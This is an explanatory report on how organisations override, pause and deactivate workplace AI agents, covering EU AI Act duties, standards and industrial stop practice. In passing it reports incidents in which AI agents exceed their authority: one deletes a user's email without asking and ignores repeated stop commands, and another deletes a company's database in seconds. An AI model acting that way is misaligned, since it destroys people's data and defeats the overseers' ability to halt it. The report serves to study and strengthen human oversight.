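# Human override and deactivation of workplace AI systems: requirements, methods and testing

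## What it means to override or deactivate an AI tool at work

Organisations increasingly hand office work, such as paying bills and sorting job applications, to AI tools. Overriding such a tool means rejecting, changing or reversing something it has produced or done, while the tool otherwise keeps running. Deactivating it means taking it out of use and removing its access until someone authorises its return. An organisation that relies on AI tools needs a procedure for both, and a way to check that the procedure works.

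Take an invented company with an AI agent in its accounts department. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps by using software tools, with limited supervision. This one reads supplier invoices, matches them to orders and pays them. It issues two payments a minute, averaging €1,500 each. At 16:00 on a Friday it starts paying invoices that the company already settled the week before. From that moment the company loses €3,000 a minute, or €180,000 an hour. If everyone has gone home and the agent runs until 09:00 on Monday, it will make 7,800 duplicate payments worth €11.7 million, supposing that the old invoices and the bank balance last that long. (These figures are illustrative, as are those for the second example below.)

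Suppose an accountant notices a problem with an AI agent that pays invoices and wants to switch it off. Closing the window on her screen may leave the agent running. She could type a message telling it to stop, but that might not work. The IT department could shut down the server, but payments already queued at the bank would still go out, and nobody would know which invoices the agent was halfway through. The bank could freeze the account, but that would also stop the payroll. Each method stops something different, so she needs to know what has to stop and for how long.

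### A slower fault

The second invented tool scores 1,000 job applicants a week and passes the top 200 to a recruiter, who reads only those. The applicants come from two equally sized and equally qualified groups, so each should get about 100 of the 200 places. But the tool slightly favors one group, and the other gets 94. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven in more than one week out of three, so the recruiter has no reason to suspect anything. If this continues for ten weeks, 60 people have lost a place, and chance would produce so large an imbalance only about three times in a thousand. The fault is then clear from the ten-week totals, though still not from any single ranking.

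Real hiring models behave in much this way. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave fourteen language models 24,024 pairs of applications each. The two applications in a pair were identical except for the name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. The largest gap in callback rates was about three percentage points, and its direction differed between models. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model tested, the name changed the answer in 5.8% of pairs, 953 times in favour of the White name and 443 times in favour of the Black one. This overall tilt towards White names was visible only in the totals, and a recruiter never sees the same application under the other name.

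*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) points out that group totals can reveal a disparity without identifying the decisions that produced it, and proposes a way to trace the disparity to individual cases. A person has to find a wrong decision before they can override it. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* warns that a biased shortlisting tool could reject hundreds of qualified candidates before anyone notices.

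Both examples are realistic. The business-software company SAP advertises an agent that processes payment requests from documents and emails and triggers the payments. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) judge, however, in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that adoption is still at an early stage. Gao and colleagues cite a June 2026 ruling in which a US federal judge held that Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, must face class-action claims of discrimination.

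### Four actions that people call "switching it off"

| Action | Invoice agent | Applicant-ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The accountant blocks one payment. The agent issues the next one 30 seconds later. | The recruiter adds one low-ranked applicant to the shortlist. The tool goes on ranking. |
| Take over a task | She removes one supplier's invoices from the agent's queue and pays them herself. | He reads every application for one vacancy himself. |
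| Pause the tool | The agent halts and keeps its queue, its place in the queue and its access to the bank. | The tool ranks nobody for now. Its settings and past scores remain, and new applications wait. |
| Deactivate the tool | IT staff cancel the agent's access to the bank and the ledger until someone authorises its return. | IT staff cut the tool off from the applicant database until someone authorises its return. |

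Designers and lawmakers already make some of these distinctions. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design pattern from Australia's national science agency, distinguishes among switching off an AI component, overriding one of its decisions, and reversing a decision after it has taken effect. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which contains the human-oversight rules of the EU's AI Act, also lists overriding an output and halting the system as separate abilities.

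Rejecting single outputs works when bad outputs are rare and easy to recognise. On the Friday in question, bad outputs come often and quickly. The agent issues two payments a minute, so if the accountant needs a minute to check each one, half of them go out unchecked. The recruiter may well overrule a low rank that looks odd to him, but this doesn't correct the bias in the other 999 scores.

Taking over a task goes further, because a person now does the work. Projects by IF, a design studio, describes the pattern as letting someone stop an AI feature and complete the task manually. The handover takes effort, which ISO (2024), the international standards body, covers in its specification on controllable AI systems. Before the accountant pays a supplier by hand, she has to find out which of its invoices the agent has already paid, or she will create duplicate payments of her own. The agent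 continues to pay the other suppliers while she does this.

A pause temporarily halts the tool and keeps its state so that it can resume. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch*, a trade-press article, describes a "soft pause" that suspends a troublesome thread or transaction queue without crashing the agent. Because a pause is easy to undo, a person who is unsure can still use it. But it leaves the agent's credential (the password, key or token that lets software use an account or service) in force, so any other process that uses the same credential can keep making payments.

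A pause also doesn't automatically leave things in a safe state, in which the system and its unfinished work cause no further harm if left alone. Suppose the agent halts just after the bank accepts a payment but before the ledger records it. Nothing looks wrong over the weekend, but when the agent resumes on Monday, it finds the invoice still marked unpaid and pays it again.

Deactivation also removes the tool's access. The "hard stop" in TechTarget's list immediately cuts network connections and revokes the agent's keys. This is disruptive, and restoring the tool takes work. Decommissioning goes further than deactivation. In an Australian Government technical standard, it means shutting down the agent's processes, decommissioning its memory, and removing or repurposing its tools and logs. A company that decommissioned its tool on Friday evening could lose the records it needs on Monday to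 work out whom it had paid twice.

### The model and the program around it

Typing "stop" is the natural first move, and it can fail because of the way these systems divide the work. A language model takes in text and produces text. It holds no password and has no connection to the bank. A surrounding program, which software engineers call a harness, supplies both. A single payment goes like this:

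1. The program sends the model the invoice, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, one of which makes payments.
2. The model returns a request in a fixed format: use the payment tool, for this supplier and this amount.
3. The program checks the request and, using the company's credential, sends the order to the bank.
4. The program passes the bank's reply back to the model as text, and the cycle begins again.

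Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its documentation (*How tool use works*) that "the model never runs anything on its own." AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes the same division of labour for the models it hosts. The third step is the relevant one for stopping a payment. *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) describes a case in which a model returns two requests together, one of them for a tool that does not exist. The program refuses that request without executing it, carries out the other, and reports both results to the model. A program can refuse payments in the same way, such as every payment above €10,000 or every payment after 16:20 on a given Friday.

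The legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues in *The Law of Stop* that the program is conventional software, so conventional measures such as revoking a credential or severing a connection will halt it, whatever text the model produces. A typed "stop" is weaker because the model processes it like any other text unless the program recognises it as a command.

An incident in February 2026 shows the difference. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to ask before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the instruction was lost when the software condensed a long history to fit the limited amount of text the model could work with. Yue repeatedly told the agent to stop, which did not help, and then ended the run from the computer that hosted it. *AI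 agents behaving badly* (2026), a collection of cases from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, adds that she had first tested the agent on a dummy inbox, and that the real one was too big. All of this rests on Yue's own account of one case, but it is what one would expect from the division between model and program, because her commands went to the model and she had to halt the program from the machine running it.

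However, Perez uses "the program" as shorthand for several pieces of software, including the one that drives the model, the connectors to each tool and the services at the other end. These may not all belong to the company that uses the agent. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished before the customer's software is notified, so a refusal at the customer's end comes too late.

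An agent may also start helper agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends limiting their number and lifespan in case they stay active after the main agent has stopped. Residual activity is work that continues after a stop, whether in helper agents, queued jobs or scheduled tasks. Because of it, the accountant may need more than one stop point, which is a place in the system where someone can halt work, such as a session, a credential or a network connection.

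### Who is involved

The provider is the organisation that supplies an AI system, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it at work. The AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, are similar. In the invoice case, a software firm is the provider and the company with the accounts department is the deployer. The software firm may rent its model from a third company that does not know about the invoices.

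The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the tool and intervene, here the accountant or the recruiter. Some texts say "operator" instead, which can be confusing because the AI Act uses that word for providers, deployers, importers and distributors, while the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's own privacy watchdog, uses it for the individual at the screen. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes oversight as including monitoring the system, evaluating its decisions and being able to intervene. The accountant can do the first two from her desk. To intervene, she may depend on operations staff, who manage servers, accounts and credentials but may never have looked at an invoice. Perez considers this division of knowledge, authority and technical means the central difficulty in stopping AI agents. On Friday afternoon, the accountant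 sees the duplicates, an administrator in another building can cancel the credential, and a finance director has to agree because a halt will also delay payments the company owes.

Complaints from suppliers and applicants are an unreliable way to detect errors. A supplier that is paid twice is unlikely to report it quickly, and a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection and has nothing to compare it with.

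### From the first fault to normal work

Suppose the accountant spots the duplicates at 16:12. She reaches the finance director, who agrees to a stop at 16:20, and the administrator cancels the credential at 16:22. Orders already waiting at the bank go out, at the same rate, until 16:25. The stopping time, measured from the start of the fault to the tool's last harmful action, is 25 minutes, and the company has lost €75,000. It lost €36,000 before anyone detected the fault, €24,000 while people decided what to do, €6,000 while they carried out the stop, and €9,000 through the leftover orders. An agreed trigger, meaning the event or evidence on which people make a stop, could have saved much more than a faster switch, which would have saved very little. For instance, a rule could have allowed a halt after three duplicates in a row without a call to the director.

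Some faults happen too fast for anyone to intervene. ICAEW reports that a coding agent at PocketOS, a car-rental software company, deleted the company's database in nine seconds while the founder was watching. A fault in the ranking tool, by contrast, may take ten weeks to detect, so it hardly matters whether stopping the tool then takes a minute or an afternoon.

After the detecting, deciding and stopping steps, someone has to confirm that the tool is off and that no residual activity remains. The invoices still need paying, so the department needs a fallback, a way of doing the work while the AI tool is off. The recruiter needs one too, and he also has to reopen ten weeks of old shortlists. The tool can then be restarted once someone has found the fault and a person with the authority to approve its return has done so.

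A company may go years without using any of these steps, so it has to rehearse them. A proof test is a periodic check for hidden faults in a rarely used protective function. For example, it may reveal that the bank still accepts a cancelled credential. In a drill, the people responsible carry out the stop procedure themselves, which may reveal a simple problem, such as a finance director who does not answer the phone on Friday afternoons.

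## What laws and standards require

Laws require parts of this procedure, but only for certain AI tools, and many of the duties have not yet taken effect. The most detailed law, the EU's AI Act, will require the makers of certain systems to provide a way of stopping them, and the organisations that use those systems to suspend them when they may be putting people at risk. These rules cover the tool that ranks job applicants but not the agent that pays invoices, even though that agent can lose €180,000 an hour.

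### Which workplace tools the AI Act covers

The duties on oversight and stopping apply to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as education, law enforcement, credit or employment. Others are high-risk because they are safety components in products that EU law already regulates. The law firm Cooley gives toys and medical devices as examples.

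The Act's employment category covers more than hiring. *Recital 57*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lists promotion, dismissal, the monitoring and evaluation of workers, and the allocation of tasks according to people's behaviour or traits. It explains that such systems can affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights. The European Commission's *Employment* page gives an "automated job matching and ranking tool" as an example, which matches the recruiter's tool.

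The tool may count as high-risk even if his company argues that the recruiter makes the final choice. The Act exempts some systems on the list, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but the European Commission denies this exemption to a system that evaluates candidates and directly affects which of them employers see. The law firm DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system may be high-risk even where a recruiter is formally responsible, if its output heavily influences who advances. In the example, the recruiter never reads the 800 applications that the tool ranks lowest, so the ranking alone rules out those applicants.

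Annex III does not list paying suppliers as a high-risk use. The Act's oversight rules aim to prevent harm to health, safety and fundamental rights, whereas a duplicate payment mainly harms the company that makes it. This limit is reasonable because a company can protect its own money, while a rejected job applicant cannot inspect the hiring tool. But it leaves the accounts department to negotiate a stop procedure with the agent's vendor. If the company also used the agent to score its clerks, that use would probably be high-risk.

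### When the duties begin

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, less than a month before they were due to apply. The duties for systems embedded in products now apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that providers need were late, and so was the setting up of national authorities to enforce the rules. The regulation also moves AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into machinery law.

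The Act will apply to tools already on the market before the relevant date only if their design changes significantly after it. A tool counts as already on the market if the first unit of its type and model was sold before that date. An employer could therefore buy a ranking tool in 2029 that the provider first sold in early 2027, and if its design had not changed, neither of them would have the duties described below. Most software changes faster than that, so much will depend on which updates count as significant. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

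The Act already requires providers and deployers of both the ranking tool and the invoice agent to take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge of the staff who work with AI. The European Parliament and Council softened this duty in July 2026, and an employer does not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Training the accountant to recognise duplicates and halt the agent would be a sensible way to meet the duty, though the Act does not specifically require that training.

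### What the provider has to make possible

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that lets overseers understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, and stay aware of the human tendency to rely on it too much. Under paragraph 4(d), in the European Commission's text, overseers must also be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output.

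The Act does not define "disregard", "override" or "reverse", but the terms suit different stages of a decision. A recruiter disregards a score if he reads the application without looking at the score. He overrides it if he moves a low-ranked applicant onto the shortlist. If the company has already sent a rejection, he has to reverse it, which is possible only if someone kept the application and the vacancy is still open. A provider that deletes applications early could therefore make rejections nearly impossible to reverse, even if scores are easy to disregard.

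Paragraph 4(e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", so that it halts in a safe state. A physical or on-screen button is therefore optional. In its non-binding guide, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), interprets the paragraph as calling for a mechanism to deactivate the system, an associated procedure, or both. Under that interpretation, a written instruction to call an administrator who cancels the tool's credential might be enough.

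The Act does not define "safe state". Perez points out that whether an agent is in one depends on where the halt takes effect and what survives it. The agent that stopped between the bank's acceptance and the ledger entry had halted, but not in a safe state. Article 14 also sets no maximum stopping time. It requires measures proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and leaves the time limit to whoever assesses those risks.

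Under paragraph 3, a provider may build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for its customer, the deployer, to implement, or do both. A firm might sell a ranking tool with no stop function and instruct customers to cut its connection to the applicant database. Whether the stop worked would then depend on the customer's IT staff. The instructions for use must state the oversight measures, so an employer should look for the stop procedure there before signing a contract.

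### What the employer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. An employer must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them the support they need. It must use the system as the provider instructs, monitor it, and keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. It must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system at the workplace. If the system helps to make decisions about people, the employer must inform them too, so job applicants should be told that a tool is ranking them.

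Paragraph 5 requires the employer to suspend use of the system if there is reason to consider that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed. The employer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale, without undue delay. After a serious incident, the employer must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

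Suspending use is a looser requirement than deactivation. The recruiter's company could arguably comply if nobody acted on the scores, even while the tool kept producing them. That would protect applicants for the moment, but the tool would still have access to their data, and a colleague who missed the announcement could keep using the rankings.

An employer may also become a provider unintentionally if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants could therefore also have the duties in Article 14. Perez objects that this can move the duty to act to a party less able to stop the system, because the firm that built it may still run it. The European Parliament and Council have since specified that the original provider must give the new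 one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and technical access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

### European and international standards

Companies often meet a general legal duty by following a technical standard. Under the AI Act, authorities presume that a provider following a harmonised standard meets the requirements the standard covers. This "presumption of conformity" applies only once the EU has published a reference to the standard in its Official Journal.

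The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3. Its table of contents, which appears in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from DIN, the German standards body, goes into more practical detail than Article 14. It lists clauses on the reaction timeframe, overload and conflict, testing for over-reliance, and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The last of these is relevant to faults like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS. About two pages of the draft cover the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing outputs and for moving to a safe state.

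The draft groups oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review of several weeks' totals is the obvious choice for a bias that emerges slowly in a ranking tool. An alert after three duplicate payments would suit the invoice agent better. The draft also includes conditions and limits for measures that a provider leaves to the deployer.

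DIN published the English draft on 7 August 2026, and the public enquiry closed on 7 October. The draft carries no presumption of conformity, and the committee can still change it, so a supplier's promise to comply with it may not match the final requirements. An employer can still use its headings as a checklist of questions for a supplier.

ISO/IEC TS 8200, the voluntary international specification on controllable AI systems, covers how to observe a system's state and its movement between states, the process and cost of transferring control, how to handle uncertainty during the transfer, and how to verify and validate all this. In the invoice case, an observable state would include which payment the agent is working on and whether the bank has accepted it. To test the transfer, the accountant would have to take over a half-finished batch and see whether she could complete it without paying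 anyone twice.

ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, is voluntary too. Its guidance on failures, as Perez summarises it, includes a plan for rolling back to an earlier version and support for turning features off. Microsoft's internal standard of 2022 requires developers to describe how long a rollback or a switched-off feature takes to reach every place where the system runs. A feature that an administrator disables at 16:22 may still be working elsewhere at 16:40.

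The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Its provision on stopping, MANAGE 2.4, calls for mechanisms to supersede, disengage or deactivate AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. It also calls for organisations to assign this responsibility and make sure the people concerned understand it. The framework has no high-risk list, so the provision applies to invoice agents as much as to hiring tools. The framework is voluntary, but a customer could make it binding on a supplier by contract.

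### Platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers companies that organise work through an app, such as delivery and ride-hailing services. It requires these companies to have enough staff to oversee their automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. The directive also protects these staff from dismissal and discipline for doing this job. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such protection, for example for an accountant who halts payments and turns out to be wrong.

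Under the directive, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for a review of certain decisions, and the platform must answer within two weeks. If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination through its own oversight, it must take steps to prevent that discrimination, which may include changing the system or no longer using it.

A directive binds member states, which then pass national laws that bind companies. The deadline for passing those laws under this directive was 2 December 2026. If a state is late, workers there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private platform, so couriers in neighbouring countries may have different enforceable rights.

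### The United States

From January 2027, Colorado law will let people who suffer an adverse outcome from certain AI-assisted decisions request human review and reconsideration, "to the extent commercially reasonable". Perez discusses this law among others that let people contest decisions in fields such as banking and employment. The right to review helps people who know that a decision went against them and suspect a mistake. It would do little about the ranking tool's bias, which no individual applicant can see. Review also comes after a decision, but the recruiter needs to be able to stop the tool before it makes a thousand more.

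Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in Congress in July 2026. It would require developers above a certain size, measured by computing power and revenue, to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. After certain incidents, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps. A developer could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stand in the meantime. The bill had not become law by October 2026, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the present term ends in early January.

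The bill places no duty on an ordinary employer, but an order under it could still force the shutdown of the model that an employer's agent runs on. The US government has already caused a similar loss of access under different powers. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including businesses whose own use of them had nothing to do with the decision. General access to the public model did not return until 1 July.

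| Text | What it requires | Whom it binds | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Means to override outputs and stop the system | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027; 2 August 2028 if embedded in products |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers, monitoring, suspension of use | Deployers of high-risk systems | Same dates |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Support for staff's AI literacy | All providers and deployers | February 2025; softened July 2026 |
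| Platform Work Directive | Staff with authority to override; human decisions on accounts | Member states, and platforms through national law | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Human review on request, where commercially reasonable | Businesses making the decisions it covers | January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown capability and obedience to federal orders | Large AI developers, if enacted | Not law |
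| prEN 18229-3 | Detailed oversight functions | Nobody; draft | No date |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200, ISO/IEC 42001, NIST framework | Controllability, rollback, deactivation | Nobody, unless a contract adopts them | Available now |

### How rare a binding stop requirement is

Perez examined forty documents that govern AI, including statutes, international principles, technical standards and the safety policies of AI companies. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something, but only three of those apply to stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, a Korean law on "intelligent informatization", and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence. The other four mostly concern stopping a service or its use. For instance, one Californian law requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has removed the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated. The provider must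 do this within 96 hours, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

The Korean law lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Under Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and the authorities can also demand its suspension. Perez considers Vietnam's law the most complete national allocation of responsibility in the survey. The EU's Act gives the overseer and the deployer the power to stop a running system, but no public authority can use the stop function that Article 14 requires.

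The figure of seven in forty depends on what counts as an entry. Thirteen of the forty are US state laws on companion chatbots that deal with much the same problem, and counting them as one entry would make the figure seven in twenty-eight. The forty also include voluntary principles and company policies, which could hardly contain a binding requirement.

More importantly for employers, the survey leaves out laws regulating activities that existed before AI was used in them. It therefore omits employment-discrimination law and sector-specific rules, such as a Texas insurance law that forbids firms reviewing medical claims from using an automated system, even in part, to make an adverse determination. That law restricts a workplace tool more firmly than most stop requirements would. The survey is good evidence that laws written for AI seldom deal with stopping it, but it does not measure how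 many legal duties an employer has.

### Who stops the tool, on what evidence, and when it returns

Perez mainly criticizes the law for providing a means of stopping a system but leaving open who should stop it, on what evidence, and when the system may return to use. *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) similarly criticized the Commission's original draft for putting little emphasis on the overseers' responsibilities.

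Article 26 of the final Act requires overseers to have authority, and Article 14 requires that they be able to interrupt the system. Together, these suggest that an employer cannot assign oversight to someone with no power to halt the tool. If the invoice agent were high-risk, making the accountant track down a finance director while payments went out would look doubtful. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, so a company could still argue that its overseer had enough authority even if stopping the system required a second signature. AESIA sensibly advises deployers to adapt the provider's governance model to their own structure and procedures, but this does not settle that argument.

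The criticism is stronger on the question of evidence. An employer must suspend use when it has "reason to consider" that there may be a risk, and the employer itself judges whether it has such a reason. The ranking tool's bias is undetectable after one week and clear after ten. After five weeks, the disadvantaged group is 30 places short, a gap that chance would produce about four times in a hundred. A cautious employer would suspend the tool at that point, while another might wait for more data. The Act sets no threshold for judging either decision wrong.

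Perez adds that the provider writes the instructions the employer uses to monitor the tool, and that the employer has no independent way to find risks the instructions omit. This is truer of faults inside the model than of faults that appear in its results. The recruiter's company can count who reached the shortlist without knowing how the model works, and is better placed to do so than the provider. But it may not know which group each applicant belongs to. The European Parliament and Council have made it easier to get this information by allowing deployers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where strictly necessary to detect bias. They also stated that this permission does not oblige deployers to look for bias.

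The Act is more specific about whom to inform than about what must happen to the system. A deployer must notify the provider and the authority, and a provider that takes corrective action must notify its distributors and deployers. Perez notes that none of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running. The Act also requires a provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs to comply, but it does not specify their obligations to each other during a stop. An employer whose agent depends on a software firm, a rented model and a bank would have to set out those obligations in its own contracts.

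Article 26 also does not explain when a suspended tool may return to service. Perez found no provision in any of the forty documents on who may authorise a return or on what evidence, and none of the headings in the draft European standard concerns restarting. The Act covers both insulin pumps and hiring software, and no single restart rule would suit both, but it could still require each deployer to set its own. Perez proposes a similar requirement for emergency orders by public authorities, in which every order would specify the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. A company could do the same whenever it suspends a tool, while the people who stopped it still remember why.

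## How machines, plants, railways and trading systems are stopped

The AI Act provides for a "stop" button and a halt in a safe state but defines neither. Engineers who build machines, chemical plants, railways and trading systems have had to work out what both mean in practice. Most of their rules also make sense for office software. The rest usually fail because an accountant or a recruiter often cannot see the danger, as a worker beside a machine can.

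### The emergency stop button

*Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out how the red emergency stop button on a factory machine must work. A person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action. The stop must be available at all times and take priority over all the machine's other functions, but it must not disable other protections, such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. It stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may affect the stopped equipment. The reset itself must not restart the machine, which someone has to do as a separate step.

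The standard also requires that workers be able to press the button without first weighing the consequences. The machine must stop without creating new hazards and without further action from the person who pressed it. Because the designer has worked out the consequences in advance, a worker who sees a sleeve caught in a roller can press the button at once.

The accountant in the invoice example, by contrast, needed the finance director's consent, which took eight minutes to get, before she could stop the system. The company could have decided months earlier that a short delay in paying suppliers matters less than a run of duplicate payments, and given her a stop button she could use without asking.

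The rules on priority and resetting also apply to AI agents, but office systems often break them. Many servers automatically restart a stopped program, because a program that stops has usually crashed. An administrator who shuts down an agent may therefore find it running again seconds later. The agent may also start working through Friday's queue as soon as the administrator restores its credential on Monday. A safer design holds the queue until someone releases it.

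When machines work together, the European Union's machinery regulation requires that their stop controls can also halt related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. For the invoice agent, the equivalent would include any helper agents and the orders waiting at the bank.

Both texts treat the button as a backup to guards and other safeguards, and manufacturers may leave it out where it would not lessen the risk, for example because it would not shorten the stopping time. Likewise, a button would probably have achieved nothing against the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, but an account without permission to delete the database would have prevented the loss.

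A stop button also works only if someone notices the danger. The recruiter could have a working button on his desk for ten weeks and never see a reason to press it.

### Three ways to stop a motor

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. *Stop-categories (EN 60204)*, a help page from the electric drive manufacturer Lenze, describes how each one stops a motor. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, and the motor coasts to a halt or a brake stops it. A category 1 stop slows the motor under control and cuts the power once it stands still. A category 2 stop slows the motor in the same way but leaves the power on, and the control system monitors the motor's position.

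An ordinary ventilation fan can safely use category 0, since it does no harm while spinning down. A robot arm may need category 1. According to a robot manual on ManualsLib, an arm may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop, because each joint brakes as fast as it can. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path, and the power goes off once it has stopped or after one second. Category 2 would suit an arm that must hold a part in place while a worker measures it. The European Union's regulation allows a stop that leaves the power on if the work requires it, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the halt.

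| Category | Machine | Invoice agent | Weakness for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once | IT staff cancel the credential, even in the middle of a payment | The ledger may not show a payment that the bank has accepted |
| 1 | Controlled stop, then power off | The agent finishes the current payment and its ledger entry, starts no others, and loses its credential | The faulty software stays in charge for a little longer |
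| 2 | Controlled stop, power stays on | The agent halts and keeps its credential, while another program checks that no payments leave | Anything else that uses the credential can still pay |

The last row describes a pause, and the other two end in deactivation. Category 1 looks best for the invoice agent in most cases. At two payments a minute, the agent needs at most 30 seconds to finish the current payment, and it can make at most one more duplicate, which would cost €1,500. Finishing the payment ensures that the ledger matches the bank's records, so the agent will not pay the same invoice again after it resumes.

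A controlled stop, however, relies on the software that has just gone wrong. The robot's one-second limit deals with this by cutting the power whether or not the arm has finished slowing down. The company could do the same by giving the agent 30 seconds to finish and then having a separate system cancel its credential. If the accountant suspects that an attacker is controlling the agent, she should have the credential cancelled immediately.

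The comparison is limited because an agent may hold several credentials, whereas a motor usually has one power supply and cannot keep driving the machine without it. Cancelling one of the agent's credentials also does not affect orders it has already sent.

### When switching off is dangerous

A robot that balances on two legs stays upright because its motors constantly correct its position. If someone presses a stop button that cuts the power, the robot falls over and may land on them. To stop safely, it needs power until it has crouched or reached a support.

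Simpler machines can have the same problem. OSHA, the US workplace-safety agency, warns in its technical manual that a robot arm can drop on a worker if a hydraulic line loses pressure. Springs, capacitors and pressurised cylinders can also hold dangerous energy. ISO 13850 notes that some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck that grips a piece of metal during machining, may have to keep running after an emergency stop.

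The order of a shutdown matters in a chemical plant. Perez explains that the running process controls heat, pressure and reactive material, and that stopping it abruptly can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release. In a simplified reactor, two chemicals give off heat as they combine, while a pump circulates cooling water. If staff cut all the power, the pump stops but the chemicals already in the vessel keep reacting. Staff should instead close the feed first and keep the pump running until the reaction has died down. In the US, even a court order that halts a workplace operation because of imminent danger must allow a safe and orderly shutdown.

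A safe state therefore depends on the system and what it is doing at the time. When the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. On current British trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes at a platform, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can carry on to a place where people can get out. In both cases, stopping immediately would leave people in a worse place.

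The safe state also has to last. The freight train that ran away into Lac-Mégantic in 2013 had been parked, but its air brakes slowly lost pressure after firefighters shut down the engine. In a process plant, a tank that is safe for an hour without cooling may be dangerous after a day.

The invoice agent is in a safe state only when it can no longer access the bank, no duplicate payment is waiting there, and the ledger and the bank's records agree on which invoices the company has paid. That state is safe only until the next payments fall due, so someone needs to know when that is. The halt may do no harm over the weekend but still leave a supplier unpaid on Wednesday.

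Switching off the ranking tool can do harm even though nothing falls or overheats. If the software then lists applicants by time of arrival and the recruiter still reads only the first 200, he has replaced one unfair filter with another, because people who applied late lose their chance however good they are. A safe state for this tool would hold back all rejections and make it obvious that the list is unranked.

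The provider of an AI tool can foresee some of this, such as the mismatch between bank and ledger, but it cannot know when an employer's payroll is due or how the employer's recruiter reads a list. The employer has to write down that part of the safe state itself.

### Automatic shutdown in process plants

Chemical plants use several layers of protection, so they do not rely on someone reaching a button in time. Perez describes layers that range from an operator who responds to an alarm, through automatic shutdown, to relief valves and physical containment. Each layer covers failures that the others may miss.

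The automatic layer, called a safety instrumented system, consists of a sensor, some logic and a valve. In the reactor, the sensor might measure pressure. When the pressure crosses a fixed limit, the logic sends a command and the valve closes the feed. The response doesn't depend on the cause, so the system can act while the operators are still working out why the pressure is high.

Plants normally keep the shutdown system separate from the controls that routinely adjust flow and temperature. If the pressure sensor used by those controls sticks at a normal reading, they keep feeding the reactor. A shutdown system that shared the sensor would not respond, but one with its own sensor, logic and valve could still work.

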